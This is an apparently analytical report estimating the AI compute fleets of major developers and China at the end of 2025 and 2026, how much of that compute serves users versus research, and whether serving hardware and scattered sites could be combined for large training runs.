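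OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Under this assumption, OpenAI had about three chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every two Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. A Hopper chip needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and counts as one H100e. A Blackwell chip needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.

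There are 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. Together, 1.48 Hopper chips and one Blackwell chip draw 4.24 kilowatts and supply 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. At 1,900 megawatts, OpenAI would have had 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full calculation, which also includes some older A100 chips and allows for errors in OpenAI's figures, gives a median of 1.74 million.

The estimate depends on whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW covered only computing equipment or whole data centers, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks it is 90% likely that OpenAI counted only the equipment. If the figure covered whole data centers, the fleet was only a little over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's reported cloud spending supports the larger estimate. It spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its rate of spending at the end of the year would have rented about 1.64 million H100e at the prices of the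 time.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. The gap may be partly because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in 2025. Anthropic also probably paid less per chip, because Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips made up about half of its fleet by power. One Amazon campus in Indiana held roughly 470,000 H100e of these chips at the end of 2025, apparently all for Anthropic, so a total of more than a million H100e is plausible.

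For Google and Meta, the number of chips is less uncertain than how the companies divide them. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million were running. Epoch assigns 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, but the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta had about 1.7 million running, and the share that went to its AI laboratory is just as uncertain.

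### The split between serving and research

Strictly, a company's reserve is only the part of its fleet that serves users. At OpenAI this was about half in 2025, when R&D took roughly $8 billion of the $16.3 billion in spending. Half of its year-end fleet is about 870,000 H100e. This number is approximate, because the split of spending over the year may not match the split of chips in December, but it is the best public figure for any company's reserve.

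Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, which suggests it had fewer than 600,000 H100e for serving. Google has not published such a split. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of Google's total computing capacity, or nearly 1.4 million H100e. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's total for DeepMind leaves only about 200,000 for serving, which seems too few for Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Either SemiAnalysis's share is too high or Epoch AI's total is too low.

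Serving has probably taken a larger share since then, at least at Anthropic. The company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips needed for serving would have grown more slowly than revenue if each chip could handle more requests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

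### Why the two should be of similar size

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that there is a reason for OpenAI's even split. A developer can get better answers by training a model more or by letting the finished model compute for longer on each request, for example by writing several answers and picking the best. Within limits, either can replace the other. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, taken from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, is that a model trained with ten times as much compute needs about a tenth as much per request to give answers of the same quality.

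Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to serve it. If it raises training to 10 units, it can cut serving to 10, and the total falls from 101 to 20. A developer that uses too much compute on training can likewise lower its total by training less and using more on serving. If increasing training compute by some factor cuts serving compute by the same factor, the total is lowest when the two are equal.

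The trade need not be one for one. Say that increasing training by β factors of ten saves α factors of ten in serving. Starting from training compute T and serving compute I, the developer can move to any pair T × 10^(−βt) and I × 10^(αt) without changing the quality of the answers. If the starting point is already the cheapest, the sum of the two must have zero slope at t = 0. That requires αI = βT, so

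**training's share of the total = α / (α + β)**

If one factor of ten in training saves two in serving, training should get two-thirds of the compute.

According to Villalobos and Atkinson's survey, training a smaller model on more text can increase training compute by up to 1.2 orders of magnitude and reduce serving compute by 0.7, which implies a training share of 37%. Generating many answers and checking them with little compute can reduce training compute by three orders of magnitude in exchange for six more in serving, which implies a training share of 67%. The theory therefore predicts that a company at either of these points could multiply its training compute by 1.5 to 2.7 if it moved all its serving compute to training, which is useful but far less than a tenfold increase.

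The theory is better at ruling out extreme splits between training and serving than at predicting an even one, because a moderate imbalance wastes little compute. If the trade is one-for-one, so that doubling training compute makes up for halving serving compute, a developer that uses three times as much compute for serving as for training wastes 13% of its total. At ten to one, it wastes 43%.

Epoch AI sees the main weakness of the argument as the possibility that developers have already used every known method of making serving cheaper, in which case serving could still grow to dominate compute use. Developers also have to train models before they know how many customers they will have, and a surge in demand like Anthropic's would push serving above the planned level. The argument also covers only the compute that goes into making a model better, while most R&D compute goes to experiments.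 OpenAI's 2024 spending on serving was within a factor of ten of its spending on final training runs, and also within a factor of ten of its spending on all R&D.

### The chips outside the leading laboratories

If the world's running AI chips totaled about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, the five developers' 6.1 million were 38% of that capacity. If installation was slower, the total was 12 million and their share was about half.

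The rest are also in use. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use only 35% of that half. Most of the remainder goes to outside customers, including Anthropic. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that users see. These systems make trillions of recommendations a day, and Meta credits them with much of its growth in 2025, so it would be reluctant to give up the chips.

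At least 7 million H100e remain after subtracting the chips used by the five laboratories and for other purposes at Google and Meta. They belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, smaller cloud companies and many others. Some of them run the leading developers' models. Microsoft, for example, serves OpenAI's models through its cloud on chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI does not control those chips and has received no share of the revenue from them since April 2026.

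Ownership of AI compute is far more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that wanted much more than its own fleet would have to rent from these companies and compete with their other customers. A government with authority over these five companies could get access to most of the world's AI compute.

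### Growth during 2026

All these fleets were much larger by the end of 2026. OpenAI internally forecast that it would have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, growth at a constant percentage rate from 1.9 GW would have put it at about 4.8 GW at the end of 2026. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by then.

Most of the new power went to Blackwell-generation or similar chips. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next-generation Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, according to Epoch AI. Blackwell chips supply about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. If OpenAI added 3.1 to 4.1 GW of them to its existing fleet, it had 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2026. Epoch AI expected roughly fourfold growth, which gives 7 million. Either way, the fleet was three to four times as large as a year earlier.

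Anthropic's spending provides another check on its capacity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the company spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure from July to September 2026, and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. In 2025 an H100e rented for $1.30 to $1.60 an hour on long contracts, and prices had since risen by about 30%. At the higher prices, Anthropic was paying for 2.2 to 2.7 million H100e in the third quarter, and would have reached about 4 million by the end of December. The power forecast of 5 to 6 GW points to 5 million or more, so a range of 4 to 6 million covers both estimates.

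Google's fleet grew quickly too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 1 million H100e of them in the second quarter of 2026 and about 2 million in the third. Those two quarters alone added 3 million to the 5 million Google owned at the start of the year, though some of the new capacity was not for Google's own use. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a 1 GW deployment for Anthropic that was already under way in September, which could account for a million H100e.

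SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, by contrast, rented some of its computing capacity to other AI developers. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX was also due to rent 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, to Google from October for $920 million a month.

At the growth rates from the earlier comparison with Berg and Ho's projection, total deliveries worldwide would have reached about 33 million H100e by June 2026 and 42 million by September. If chips take one to two quarters to start running after delivery, 33 to 42 million were running at the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic together would have had about 30% of them, up from 18% a year earlier.

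### China's stock

China's capacity is the hardest to estimate, because some of it arrived illegally and much of it is in other countries. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried two methods. The first, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the known and suspected sources of chips and arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

- **Legal imports:** about 460,000. Nearly 1.5 million of these chips are H20s, a model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with little arithmetic speed, so they count as only 224,000 H100e.
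- **Smuggled chips:** about 450,000, with a range from 190,000 to 1.3 million.
- **Chinese-made chips:** about 900,000, of which Huawei made 700,000.
- **Chips rented abroad:** about 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Most are in Southeast Asia.

ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of a single plot involving $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

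A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the work Chinese companies do with their chips. It estimates that serving needs 237,000 H100e running around the clock. If serving chips are busy 55% of the time, serving needs 431,000 of them, and training needs another 128,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are at work at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or waiting between runs. Dividing the total of 559,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million again.

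ChinaTalk's two writers did not share their numbers beforehand, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second method depends on a percentage that nobody has measured. With 10% in place of 20%, it gives 5.6 million, and with 30% it gives 1.9 million. If the percentage is near 20%, most of China's chips are already free, and China could assemble a large training run without taking any capacity away from users. More likely, the second method missed some uses, as its author admits it may have.

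The rented part is especially uncertain because cloud providers do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) puts what Chinese companies could be using through these providers between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection is weak for a run inside a single foreign data center, where nearly all the traffic is between chips on the same site.

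American law is a more serious obstacle. Since November 19, 2026, the US has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that the rule affects more than a third of China's capacity, probably including some of its best chips.

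Chinese companies would struggle to replace those chips with domestic ones because they lack high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI also says that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

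The sites in China are small by American standards. Alibaba's Zhangbei data center had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 81,000 for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in November and projects 141,000 for early 2028.

### The largest run and the largest site so far

The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have almost certainly exceeded that since, but they rarely say how much compute they used. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI had to infer the amount from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that models enter its database only once the public knows of them, so runs in progress are missing.

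Evidence about later runs is limited. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that the biggest models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is no more than Grok 4 took. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports that in April 2026 Elon Musk described a model with 10 trillion weights that was training at Colossus 2, with about two months of pre-training. The site then had about 560,000 H100e, which together could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two months, at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, but SpaceXAI was also training six other models there.

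The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run finishing in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as Grok 4's. The largest run by then will probably be between 1 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest site by electrical power is Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 megawatts in November, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 ahead in computing power, with about 1.1 million H100e to New Carlisle's 820,000, because New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips do less arithmetic per watt. It expected Abilene and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach about a million H100e each by November. These estimates have sizable errors, so the order could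 be different.

At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about two weeks. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026 was five to six times as large as Colossus 2, and the world's running chips together were 30 to 38 times as large. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so no single company has the whole site available to it.

### What the chips could train

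Each million H100e in these counts could supply about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute over 100 days, based on the formula for run size with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

| Chips | Date | Million H100e | 100-day run, FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's serving half | End of 2025 | 0.87 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | End of 2025 | 1.74 | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 |
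| All of Google's running chips | End of 2025 | 3.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 24 |
| The five developers together | End of 2025 | 6.1 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 42 |
| All running AI chips in the world | End of 2025 | 16 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 110 |
| China's stock, with chips rented abroad | Early 2026 | 2.8 | 9.7 × 10²⁷ | 19 |
| Colossus 2 | Late 2026 | 1.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 8 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | End of 2026 | 5.5–7 | 1.9–2.4 × 10²⁸ | 38–48 |
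| All running AI chips in the world | End of 2026 | 33–42 | 1.1–1.5 × 10²⁹ | 230–290 |

These figures are upper limits for 16-bit training because they assume that every chip can join the same run. The H100e is a suitable unit here, since Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

The last column probably overstates what the reserve could train. If some developer has already finished a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every multiple is ten times too high. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2026 could then support a training run four or five times as large as the largest so far. If the company still used half of its chips for serving, switching that half to training would support a run only about twice as large as the largest so far.

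The reserve also looks less remarkable given how fast capacity is growing. By late 2026 a single site could perform a larger run than OpenAI's entire serving fleet could have a year earlier. Moving the serving half of OpenAI's capacity to training would have doubled its training compute, but its capacity was growing three- to fourfold a year, so waiting about six months would have achieved the same. The reserve matters most to a developer that cannot wait that long or expects to be unable to buy more chips.

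China's row shows that the size of a possible run depends heavily on joining sites together. In theory, the country's whole stock could support a run 19 times the size of Grok 4's, but 100 days at Zhangbei alone would yield about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 took.

### The disclosure that would help most

OpenAI's fleet is the best documented of the large fleets because the company published three power figures. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the top of Epoch AI's range is more than 2.5 times the bottom. For Chinese rentals, the higher published bound is 13 times the lower one.

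In each case the missing information is who uses the chips, which their owners know. The most useful single disclosure would be a regular statement from the five largest owners of how much capacity each internal division and major customer uses. It would show DeepMind's and Meta's shares and most of Anthropic's total, and replace much of the guesswork about China. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and ChinaTalk argues for reviving the proposal.

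Such statements would still omit the split between serving and research, which a cloud company may be unable to see. Only the developers can supply that split and the compute used in their largest training runs. Without those two figures, an outsider who knew the size of a fleet almost exactly could still misjudge by several times how much larger a run the developer could train with its reserve than any it has already trained.

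## Whether servers built for serving can train together

The estimates of what each fleet could train assumed that all its chips can join one run. Inside a data center, whether they can depends mostly on the network. Chips that serve users exchange a lot of data within their rack and little with other racks. Training needs fast links both within racks and between them. If operators saved money by giving their serving racks slow links to the rest of the building, those racks would make a poor training cluster.

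### Two networks

The scale-up network connects the chips in one rack or pod over very fast links. The scale-out network connects racks or pods within the data center over slower links. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) also describes a third layer, a front-end network that connects the servers to storage and ordinary computers. Google also uses this front-end network to link separate sites.

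Manufacturers usually give scale-up speeds in bytes per second, counting both directions, and scale-out speeds in bits per second, counting only one. The table converts both to gigabytes per second in one direction.

| System | Chips in one scale-up network | Memory per chip | Scale-up speed per chip | Scale-out speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 72 | 290 GB | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
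| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 72 | 288 GB | 1,500 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) | 9,216 | 192 GB | 600 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s | up to 50 GB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | 144 GB | 1,100 GB/s | 25 GB/s |

*Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) gives the scale-out speeds for the two Nvidia systems, and the other Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia. The Ironwood figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* gives 28,800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) out of a group of 144 Trainium3 chips, or 200 Gb/s per chip. The Trainium3 scale-up figure is based on the assumption that Amazon counts both directions, as Nvidia and Google do.

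Network speed drops ninefold when data leaves a GB300's 72-chip rack. On Ironwood it drops 48-fold, but only when data leaves a pod of 9,216 chips. A slow scale-out link matters much less when thousands of chips share a fast network within the pod.

### What training sends over each network

Engineers split a training job in several ways, usually at the same time. In a dense model with one trillion weights and 128 layers, for example, each layer might pass on 25,600 numbers per token, which take 51 kilobytes in 16-bit form. If one copy of the model fills a GB300 rack and the chips reach 40% utilization, the rack needs about 90 microseconds of arithmetic for each token.

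Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must add these results together before the next layer can start. The usual version does this addition twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so every chip sends about 52 megabytes per token. That takes about 60 microseconds on the rack's scale-up links. Over the scale-out network it would take about 520 microseconds, nearly six times as long as the arithmetic, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside the rack.

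Expert parallelism is for sparse models, which use only some of their blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so a token's data travels to the right chips and back at every sparse layer. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, point out that any chip may have to send data to any other, which suits a different layout from the grid Google uses for training. On the grid, data may need 16 hops to cross 1,024 chips. Google's new layout for its serving chip, the TPU 8i, cuts this to seven. Expert-parallel traffic also belongs on the scale-up network where possible.

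Pipeline parallelism sends far less data. Different racks hold different layers, and each rack passes its results to the next. Each boundary between racks carries 51 kilobytes per token forward and the same amount back, about a five-hundredth of what a single chip sends in tensor parallelism. The scale-out network can handle this easily. The drawback is that later racks sit idle until the first results reach them. Engineers reduce this idle time by feeding the batch through in small pieces.

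In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. At the end of each step, the copies combine their gradients so that they all update their weights in the same way. The amount of data they exchange depends on the number of weights, not the number of tokens. Because the copies sit in different racks, this exchange has to cross the scale-out network, and it is the one most likely to be delayed if that network is slow.

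### Why serving sends less

At 8 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model takes up 1 terabyte. A GB300 rack has about 21 terabytes of fast memory, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Deploys World's First Production GB300 Supercluster for OpenAI*, so a copy fits in one rack with plenty of room for users' conversations. The copies have no updates to exchange, and the data entering and leaving the rack is mostly text.

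One larger flow occurs when operators run prefill on one rack and decode on another, because they then have to move the stored intermediate results for the prompt. If a model keeps 100 kilobytes per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces 10 gigabytes. A single GB300 link would move that in 0.1 seconds. A link at Ironwood's speed would take 0.8 seconds, a delay users might notice. Operators therefore have some reason to install decent scale-out links even at a site they will never use for training.

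Serving large sparse models needs a scale-up network about as good as training does. The dispute is really about the scale-out network.

### One exchange of updates

For the trillion-weight model, a full set of 16-bit updates is 2 terabytes. In the standard method each copy sends about twice that amount, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the result. All the chips that hold a copy share the work, so

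**exchange time = 4 bytes × number of weights ÷ (chips per copy × scale-out speed per chip)**

With one copy per 72-chip rack at 100 GB/s, this is 4 terabytes divided by 7.2 terabytes per second, or 0.56 seconds.

| Scale-out speed per chip | Exchange time | Share of a 10-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 Gb/s (Vera Rubin) | 0.28 s | 3% |
| 800 Gb/s (GB300) | 0.56 s | 6% |
| 400 Gb/s (GB200, the model before GB300) | 1.1 s | 11% |
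| 200 Gb/s | 2.2 s | 22% |
| 100 Gb/s | 4.4 s | 44% |
| 50 Gb/s | 8.9 s | 89% |
| 10 Gb/s | 44 s | 444% |

The real loss can be much smaller, because chips can send the gradients for one layer while they compute those for the next. The backward pass is two-thirds of the arithmetic, or 6.7 seconds of a 10-second step. In principle, a well-written program could fit the whole exchange into that time at any speed above about 67 Gb/s. Some switches also add some of the gradients together, which Microsoft says doubles the effective bandwidth.

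The table would be misleading for Google's pods, where many copies of the model share one scale-up network. The copies first combine their gradients inside the pod, which takes about a tenth of a second. The pod's 9,216 chips then share the work of sending one combined set to the other pods. This takes 0.035 seconds at 12.5 GB/s per chip, so it hardly matters that Ironwood's scale-out links are an eighth as fast as a GB300's.

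The same method reduces the effect of an oversubscribed network, meaning one whose upper layers cannot carry all the traffic the chips below could send at once. Suppose a site has blocks of 64 GB300 racks, with full speed inside each block but only a quarter of that speed between blocks. If the racks combine their gradients within each block first, the exchange between blocks adds only 0.035 seconds. If the bottleneck is at the rack instead, the exchange takes 2.2 seconds. An operator could save a good deal of money on the top layer of its network without making the site much worse for training.

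In a 10-second step, one rack processes about 108,000 tokens, so the batch would be 150 million tokens on 100,000 GPUs and 1.5 billion on a million. Beyond some size, adding tokens to a batch barely improves the resulting adjustment. If engineers kept the batch at 150 million tokens, a million GPUs would finish the arithmetic in one second, and a 0.56-second exchange would be a serious burden. Engineers could shorten the exchange by using pipeline parallelism to spread each copy of the model over ten racks. Ten times as many chips would then share each copy's exchange, bringing it back to about 6% of the step.

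For 72-chip racks, the network is a serious obstacle only if the link to each chip is very slow, somewhere below 100 Gb/s. Training might still be possible even then, because low-communication methods, developed mainly for distant sites, exchange updates far less often.

### How operators wire serving sites

Microsoft describes its newest large sites as usable for either training or serving. It had a cluster of GB300 racks running for OpenAI in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Nvidia says the cluster has 4,608 GPUs, each with 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth. The network is non-blocking, so every GPU can send at full speed at the same time. Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, described the cluster as what OpenAI needed to "serve multitrillion-parameter models". So at least one cluster that Nvidia presented as a serving machine has a full training network.

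Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a larger design called Fairwater, which connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one flat network, also at 800 Gb/s each. Microsoft says the design suits training frontier models but is also "built with fungibility in mind", so that the same chips can be used for different jobs.

In Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive gave two commercial reasons to pay for a general-purpose network. He expected to use the sites for training first, and later for generating data and for serving. He also worried about fitting a building too closely to one kind of model, since a single advance in model design could make the building's whole network layout useless.

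Anthropic appears to move chips between jobs routinely. Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview with the company's finance chief, describes daily meetings that divide compute among model development, internal use and customers, and says that Anthropic uses Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs interchangeably. Such reallocation would be hard if the chips used for serving could do nothing else. But much of model development is small experiments and reinforcement learning, so daily reallocation doesn't prove that all the chips could work together in one large training run.

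The best evidence for a split between training and serving hardware is that Google makes a separate chip for each, though either chip can do both jobs. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the needs of pre-training, post-training and serving "have diverged". A pod holds at most 1,152 of the serving chips, compared with 9,600 of the training chips. Google gives detailed scale-out speeds only for the training chip, and Vahdat says the company derived the network's bandwidth targets from the needs of trillion-parameter training.

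StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* says that the two chips share a network fabric, but the serving chip's links to that fabric could still be slower than the training chip's. If the serving chip has only Ironwood's 100 Gb/s, a pod of 1,024 chips would need 0.31 seconds to exchange updates for the trillion-weight model, or 3% of a 10-second step. A serving chip with links that slow could still take part in a training run.

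Some serving capacity is poorly connected. Modal rents GPUs from many clouds and runs its customers' programs on them. Its engineers considered using idle GPUs to train language models, but *Recycling the World Computer* reports that they could not rely on fast links between servers, and that some GPUs were in different regions. They rated distributed training the worst fit of five possible uses and went back to inference. The pool was also tiny, at about 300,000 idle GPU-hours a month on chips with at least 80 GB of memory, or roughly 400 GPUs running continuously. Scattered rented capacity probably adds little to what any company could turn to training, but Modal's case is not evidence about the large sites that serve OpenAI's or Anthropic's users.

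Location may reduce the reserve more than wiring does. Nadella said that Microsoft has to serve models all over the world, and that European rules prevent it from handling some requests in Texas. A small regional site can have too few chips for a very large run, even if they have excellent links to one another, unless the operator can connect them to other sites.

On balance, the evidence favors uniform wiring at the large new sites, but it is not conclusive because the operators were advertising their best clusters and had no reason to mention cheaper ones. The large new sites matter most because fleets have been growing so fast that most of their capacity is recent.

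### Memory

Training the trillion-weight model takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The weights and the gradient take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit copy of the weights takes 4, and the optimizer's records take 8. That comes to 16 terabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for serving at 8 bits per weight. A GB300 rack can hold this, with about 5 terabytes left for intermediate results.

Training on older chips takes larger groups because each chip has less memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so one training copy would fill at least 200 of them. Google's Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, has 32 GB per chip and 256 chips per pod, or just under 9 terabytes, so one pod could serve the model but not train it. Engineers can ease the shortage by dividing the optimizer's records among the copies instead of storing a full set with each copy. Memory therefore affects how engineers arrange a run more than whether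 they can do it.

A few chips are exceptions. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists the Groq 3 inference chip with only about 500 megabytes of memory, so it would take about 32,000 of them to hold 16 terabytes.

### Mixed chips

A serving fleet usually contains several generations of chips, and requests can go to whichever are free. But in synchronous training, faster chips must wait for the slowest group to finish each step. An Ironwood chip does 16-bit arithmetic about five times as fast as a TPU v5p, which is two generations older. If both received equal shares of a batch, the Ironwood chips would be idle for about four-fifths of each step.

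Engineers can avoid most of this waste by giving each group work in proportion to its speed. For equal numbers of v5p, Trillium and Ironwood chips, the shares would be about 12%, 25% and 63%. Each copy of the model would have to run on chips of a single generation, and the program would need a separate layout for each generation. Combining Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips in one synchronous run would be harder, because they use different low-level software and their arithmetic can differ slightly. Anthropic can move work among the three, but this does not show that it can run one training job across all of them.

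### Failures and power swings

A synchronous run loses a larger share of its potential work to failures as it grows. In simulations from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, goodput falls from 88% at 150,000 chips to 40% at 2.4 million, even with software that can carry on without the failed chips. Sixteen times as many chips therefore do only about seven times as much useful work. If every failure stops the whole run, goodput falls from 72% to 18% over the same range, and useful work grows only fourfold.

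These losses apply to purpose-built training clusters too. A serving site could lose more if its operator had tolerated faults that only show up in training. Google monitors its training network at intervals of less than a millisecond and looks for slow machines, according to Siman-Tov and Singh. A company that switched serving racks to training would probably spend the first days or weeks finding and removing weak parts.

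Large training jobs also make a site's power use swing, since thousands of chips compute and pause together. Microsoft lists three remedies for this at Fairwater: software that adds artificial work during pauses, power limits on the GPUs, and energy storage at the site. A serving site might lack the storage, but its operator could add the software without new equipment, though this would waste some electricity.

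### What rewiring would involve

If only the upper layers of a site's network lack bandwidth, the operator can add switches, optical parts and fiber without opening the servers. Siman-Tov and Singh say Google keeps its network layers separate so it can upgrade each one independently. If the links out of each rack lack bandwidth, the operator also has to fit new network cards. As an indication of the work involved, Nvidia doubled this bandwidth between GB300 and Vera Rubin by going from 72 network ports per rack to 144.

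The network needs many parts. In a non-blocking network with two layers of switches, each GPU needs one cable to the first layer and, on average, another from there to the second. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needs 200,000 cables, which have 400,000 ends. Nadella said one Fairwater building has about five million network connections.

He also said that the Atlanta site took about 90 days from handover to its first real workload. Rewiring a data center already in use could take about as long, even with all the parts on hand, and the chips couldn't serve users while technicians worked on their racks. A developer in a hurry would do better to train more slowly on the existing network, unless its links had very low bandwidth.

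### Which facts would settle it

The most useful fact to learn would be the scale-out network speed per chip on the racks that mainly serve users. If it is 400 Gb/s or more on Nvidia racks, the network would slow training only slightly, and most of the chips at a large site could train together. If it is below 100 Gb/s, using these chips for training would depend on low-communication methods, and limiting network bandwidth might work as a treaty measure.

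Outsiders would also need to know how many racks can exchange data at full speed, how much less bandwidth connects those groups of racks to each other, and how many chips of each generation share one network. Cloud customers can already look up some per-chip speeds, but only the operator usually knows how large the full-speed groups are. The most direct evidence would be a published training run, with utilization and goodput reported, on racks that had been serving users shortly before.

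## Training one model across scattered sites

A single data center, however well wired, holds only part of a developer's fleet. At the end of 2026, the largest site had about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used in total. To train one model on chips at several sites, a developer has to link data centers that may be thousands of kilometers apart. If there is enough fiber between them, the sites can exchange updates at every step, as in ordinary synchronous training. Otherwise, the developer can use low-communication training, in which each site works alone for many steps between exchanges.

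### Ordinary training over long-distance fiber

Take a model with one trillion weights and training steps that last 10 seconds. If each site sends a 16-bit number for every weight at every step, the average flow is

**10¹² weights × 16 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s)**

An ordinary business internet connection carries about 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so it would be 160 times too slow. By Epoch AI's figures, one pair of dedicated optical fibers can carry 64 channels of 800 Gb/s each, or about 51 Tb/s. Finishing each exchange in half a second, so that it lengthens a 10-second step by at most 5%, would require 32 Tb/s, which still fits on one pair.

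Epoch AI also analyzed a much harder case, a 10 GW run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each step takes about 4.8 seconds. Keeping the exchange under a quarter of a second requires a 6,000 Tb/s connection between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Distance adds little delay, since light travels the length of the ring in 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

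Bandwidth between sites is cheap for anyone who plans ahead. But a new fiber route across several states needs permits, so a company or government that wants to use its reserve soon has to work with existing fiber. Low-communication training makes much slower links usable. Its newest versions also handle failures and chips of different speeds better, which would help even where fiber is plentiful.

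### DiLoCo's inner and outer steps

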